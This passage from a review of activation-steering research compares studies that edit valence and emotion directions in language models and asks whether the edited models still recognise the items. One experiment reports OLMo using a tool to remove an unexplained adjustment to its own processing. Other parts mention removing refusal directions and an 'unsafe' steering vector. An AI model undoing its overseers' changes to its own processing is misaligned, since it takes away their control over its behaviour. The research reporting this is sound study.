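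Averaged over the two questions, with the sign of the second reversed, the effect was larger than that of the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. But the evidence is still weak in two of them. In Qwen3-32B, the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding a zone, and in Gemma it shrank at the largest doses.

Berg and Kaiser built vectors for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow as a stricter control than random directions. All three were nearly orthogonal to the valence vector, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.07. The researchers first tested the vectors by steering each model while it answered questions such as whether its surroundings were indoor or outdoor. Across the seven models, three concepts and two steering directions, the answer moved the intended way in 35 of 42 cases. In the five models with robust valence effects, these vectors moved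 the choice of zone less than the valence vector did. Some pushed the choice the same way whether the steering was positive or negative, which suggests a general reaction to being steered.

The value seems to attach to the zone instead of to the model's own visit. When the transcripts described visits by someone called Maya, steering those visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did (ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models). Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. This result is more relevant to whether a network can hold an evaluation of a thing, because the label itself has acquired a value, though it might disappoint someone looking for feelings in the model.

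### Did the model still recognise the zones?

Berg and Kaiser tested this only through memory for the text. After conditioning, with the steering off, they asked each model to repeat the first passage about one of the zones word for word and scored how closely the characters matched. As the dose increased, accuracy stayed broadly constant in five models but fell in Gemma and Mistral. Five models showed a robust effect on choice, but one of them was Mistral, so only four combined that effect with stable recall. The size of the push doesn't explain the drops in accuracy, since the full-strength push was proportionally the largest in Mistral and the smallest in Gemma.

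They conclude that the results support a separation between emotional and semantic memory. That is plausible, but repeating a passage is a poor test of semantic memory. A model can copy words from earlier in a conversation without using much of their meaning, just as a person can copy out a sentence in a language they don't know.

The steering could therefore have changed what the model takes a zone to be like. When the model wrote under negative steering, the same vector produced flickering lights and long shadows, so it can add descriptive content. Perhaps the model avoids the zone because it represents it as a dark, dangerous place, which would also explain why it expects Sam to avoid it. Berg and Kaiser asked whether the surroundings were indoor or outdoor, but they used this question to check the other vectors. Asking it after valence conditioning, along with questions about the zone's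 lighting or noise, would test recognition much more directly.

A meaningless label also has very little conceptual content that the treatment could damage. The experiment shows that a model can learn a new value for something and act on it, but not that the model would still recognise a rich concept such as "wasp" after the same treatment.

### The link to choice appears in preference training

Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment on four stages of OLMo-2-32B to find out when models learn to act on hidden valence. They tested the base model, the model after training on example conversations, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final version. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The effect of hidden valence was nearly absent in the base model, still small after the example conversations, and close to its final size after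 DPO.

The valence vector hardly changed across the four stages, with cosine similarities of at least 0.995 between vectors built separately at each one. Preference training therefore seems to have taught the model to use a direction it already had. The base model barely responded to the emotional wording of the transcripts, so it may not have treated the final question as a real choice. But training on example conversations should already have taught the model to answer questions, and the largest increase came later.

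*The Value Axis* reports a related effect of the same training method, DPO. Training a model to prefer one word from a list, such as "grapefruit", raised the value that the model assigned to that word internally. The trained model also justified its work less when the word appeared in coding problems, much as it did when steered towards high value. So preference training can change the value a model assigns to a particular item, and that value can affect behaviour unrelated to the item.

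In a last experiment, OLMo could call a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It did so on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 21% at half that strength, 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% with random directions. When it could apply positive steering to itself, it did so hardly more often under imposed steering than without it. The experiment didn't separate the effect of hidden valence from that of the text the model wrote while steered. Berg and Kaiser don't take any of their results to show that the model experiences anything.

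### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues edited the value that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to things it already knew about. They listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They summarised the answers as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and the fraud 583.

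Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors' activation at the words describing it. Activities with higher activation on "blissful" tended to have higher Elo scores (correlation 0.71), and those with higher activation on "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words describing the activities in one half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against a rival would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's readings had predicted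 preferences. All the vectors had the same strength, so a general disturbance from steering can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them.

Hong (2026) repeated this part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed the link between emotion readings and preferences. The correlation for steering was even larger in magnitude, at 0.962. But Hong also reports that steering changed Llama's behaviour differently from Claude's, so the causal result may depend on the model.

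The pushes were large enough that they might have impaired Claude's understanding of the activities. Each was half as long as a typical activation, about eight times the largest push that Gilg and colleagues used when they steered choices with the preference vector. Sofroniew and colleagues examined how steering affected this understanding, but they put the details in an appendix and don't give the result in the main text. Their conclusion that the vectors influence stated preferences doesn't depend on that result, but a claim that the vectors change only the evaluation would.

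*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations in which that emotion usually occurs. If the "hostile" representation partly encodes conflict, steering with it might make Claude represent "format data into tables" as a task for an abusive client. Claude would then have good reason to avoid the task, but the edit would have changed how Claude represents the activity as well as how it values it. Asking Claude to describe the activity while steered would help show whether this had happened.

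### Pain and pleasure in a number game

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for a valence direction that affects a simpler choice. Gemma-2-9B had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In some prompts, picking 3 would also cause pain, and in others, picking 2 would also bring pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity of the pain or pleasure either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" upwards.

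Without pain or pleasure, Gemma picked 3 every time. With pain attached to 3, it almost never did, however mild the pain. Gemma gave up a point for pleasure in 98% of trials when the prompt stated the intensity as a number, but in only 0.25% when the prompt described it in words, even though the words went up to "exhilarating". If the model were weighing how good the pleasure was, the format shouldn't matter this much.

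Bianco and Shiller's probes perfectly distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the earliest layers (AUC 1.00), while a classifier that counted words reached 0.741. This comparison provides little evidence about valence because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so a word counter should also sort them perfectly. Bianco and Shiller also scored the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them.

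The steering tests used a valence direction, calculated as the difference between the average activations for pleasure and pain. At layer 15, small pushes along this direction had no effect. The model's probability of choosing 2 over 3 was about 78% before steering. The largest push towards pleasure raised it to 90%, and the largest push towards pain lowered it to 42%. A push of the same size along a direction that directly favours the word "2" over "3" changed the gap between their logits about 40 to 50 times as much. Removing the valence direction at layer 15 changed this gap by only 0.125, from a baseline of 1.25. At layer 13, steering along the valence direction had the opposite of the intended effect.

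These are weak results, as Bianco and Shiller largely acknowledge. They used small sets of prompts, gave no uncertainty intervals, and didn't compare the direction with random ones, so some of the effect could come from the size of the push alone. They also examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. They didn't test recognition, though they could easily have asked the steered model which number causes pain and how many points it earns. If steering made the model confuse the options, its choice could change even if how it evaluates pain did not.

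### One steering vector can carry several concepts

All three studies built their directions by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from the average for another, so the directions also include any other differences between the two sets. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much these other differences contribute in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They studied two vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, one contrasting medical text with general text and the other contrasting unsafe replies with safe ones.

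They first matched each activation from the positive set with the most similar one from the negative set and subtracted. They then used a small sparse autoencoder to break these differences into 16 candidate directions. To find out what each direction meant, they steered a model with it and had another language model describe how the replies changed.

Much of the "unsafe" vector was descriptive, despite its evaluative name. It broke down mostly into topics, including hacking, explosives, disinformation and emotional manipulation. It also contained components for objecting to a request, for example by calling it illegal. These components work against the rest of the vector, which helps explain why adding the whole vector often failed to make replies less safe.

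Hiramatsu and colleagues also measured how consistent each vector's effect was. They steered replies to 128 unrelated instructions, had a language model name the main concept in each, and compared the names. The names were more alike for the separated directions than for the original vector in seven of eight combinations of data set, model and layer. In the exception, the original "unsafe" vector was mostly about cyberattacks. Part of the advantage comes from selection, because the researchers kept only directions that language-model judges found relevant and distinct. The same selection also improved randomly chosen differences, though usually by less.

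They didn't analyse a valence vector, and better-matched texts should give a cleaner one. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion. Berg and Kaiser's passages are less closely matched. The pleasant ones include simmering soup and a quiet campsite, and the unpleasant ones include an overflowing inbox and a password that won't work, so their vector could contain some information about leisure and work. Breaking it down in the same way, then repeating the zone experiment with only the evaluative parts, would show whether the descriptive parts matter.

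### What researchers edited and what they checked

None of the studies in the table ran the full test. Kozlowski and colleagues came closest to testing whether the model still recognises the edited item. In preliminary trials, they checked that it could still define words after they edited the embeddings. Cho and colleagues included factual ratings as a control, but those ratings were about other items. Gilg and colleagues could add a recognition test with little extra work, because the model goes on to complete the task it chose, and a judge could score whether it did the task it was given.

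Where researchers did test knowledge or judgment, the results were mixed. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, steering models towards agreement made them invent false reasons for false answers, though that edit wasn't purely evaluative because the axis also tracks truth. A less effective edit isn't necessarily safer. In Reblitz-Richardson's refusal experiments, removing the direction stopped refusals completely in OLMo-3 and Qwen but only about halved them in Llama, yet Llama was the only model whose moral judgment clearly suffered.

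| Study | Edit | Behaviour that changed | Recognition measure | Result of that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Kaiser | Valence vector added while the model processed visits to one zone | Choice of zone, robustly in five of seven models | Word-for-word recall of a passage about the zone | Stable in five models, worse in Gemma and Mistral |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Emotion vectors added to descriptions of activities | Elo scores: +212 for "blissful", −303 for "hostile" | Understanding of the options | Not given in the main text |
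| Bianco and Shiller | Pleasure–pain direction added or removed | Preference for 2 over 3, modestly and only with large pushes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference vector added to one task and subtracted from another | Choice of task, from about 1% to 99% in Gemma | None for the tasks; coherence of the text only | Text mostly coherent |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Words moved along axes such as beautiful–ugly | The word's association with the target property | Other associations of the same word; naming and defining not measured | Overlapping associations also changed |
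| Kozlowski and colleagues | Word embeddings moved along similar axes | Associations, including ones not targeted | Definitions, in preliminary trials | Intact at the strength used |
| Lu and colleagues | Valence-assent axis added | Opinions and sentiment judgments | Factual questions, though not about an edited item | More false answers with false reasons |
| Cho and colleagues | Morality vector reversed | Moral ratings got worse; price and grammar ratings improved | Ratings of animal size, state temperature and wetness of weather | No consistent change |
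| Reblitz-Richardson | Refusal direction removed | Fewer refusals | 48 questions about right and wrong; naming and defining not measured | Intact in OLMo-3, no clear damage in Qwen, worse in Llama |
| Yu and colleagues | Vectors for moral foundations added | Answers to a questionnaire about moral values | General knowledge only (MMLU) | Largely preserved |
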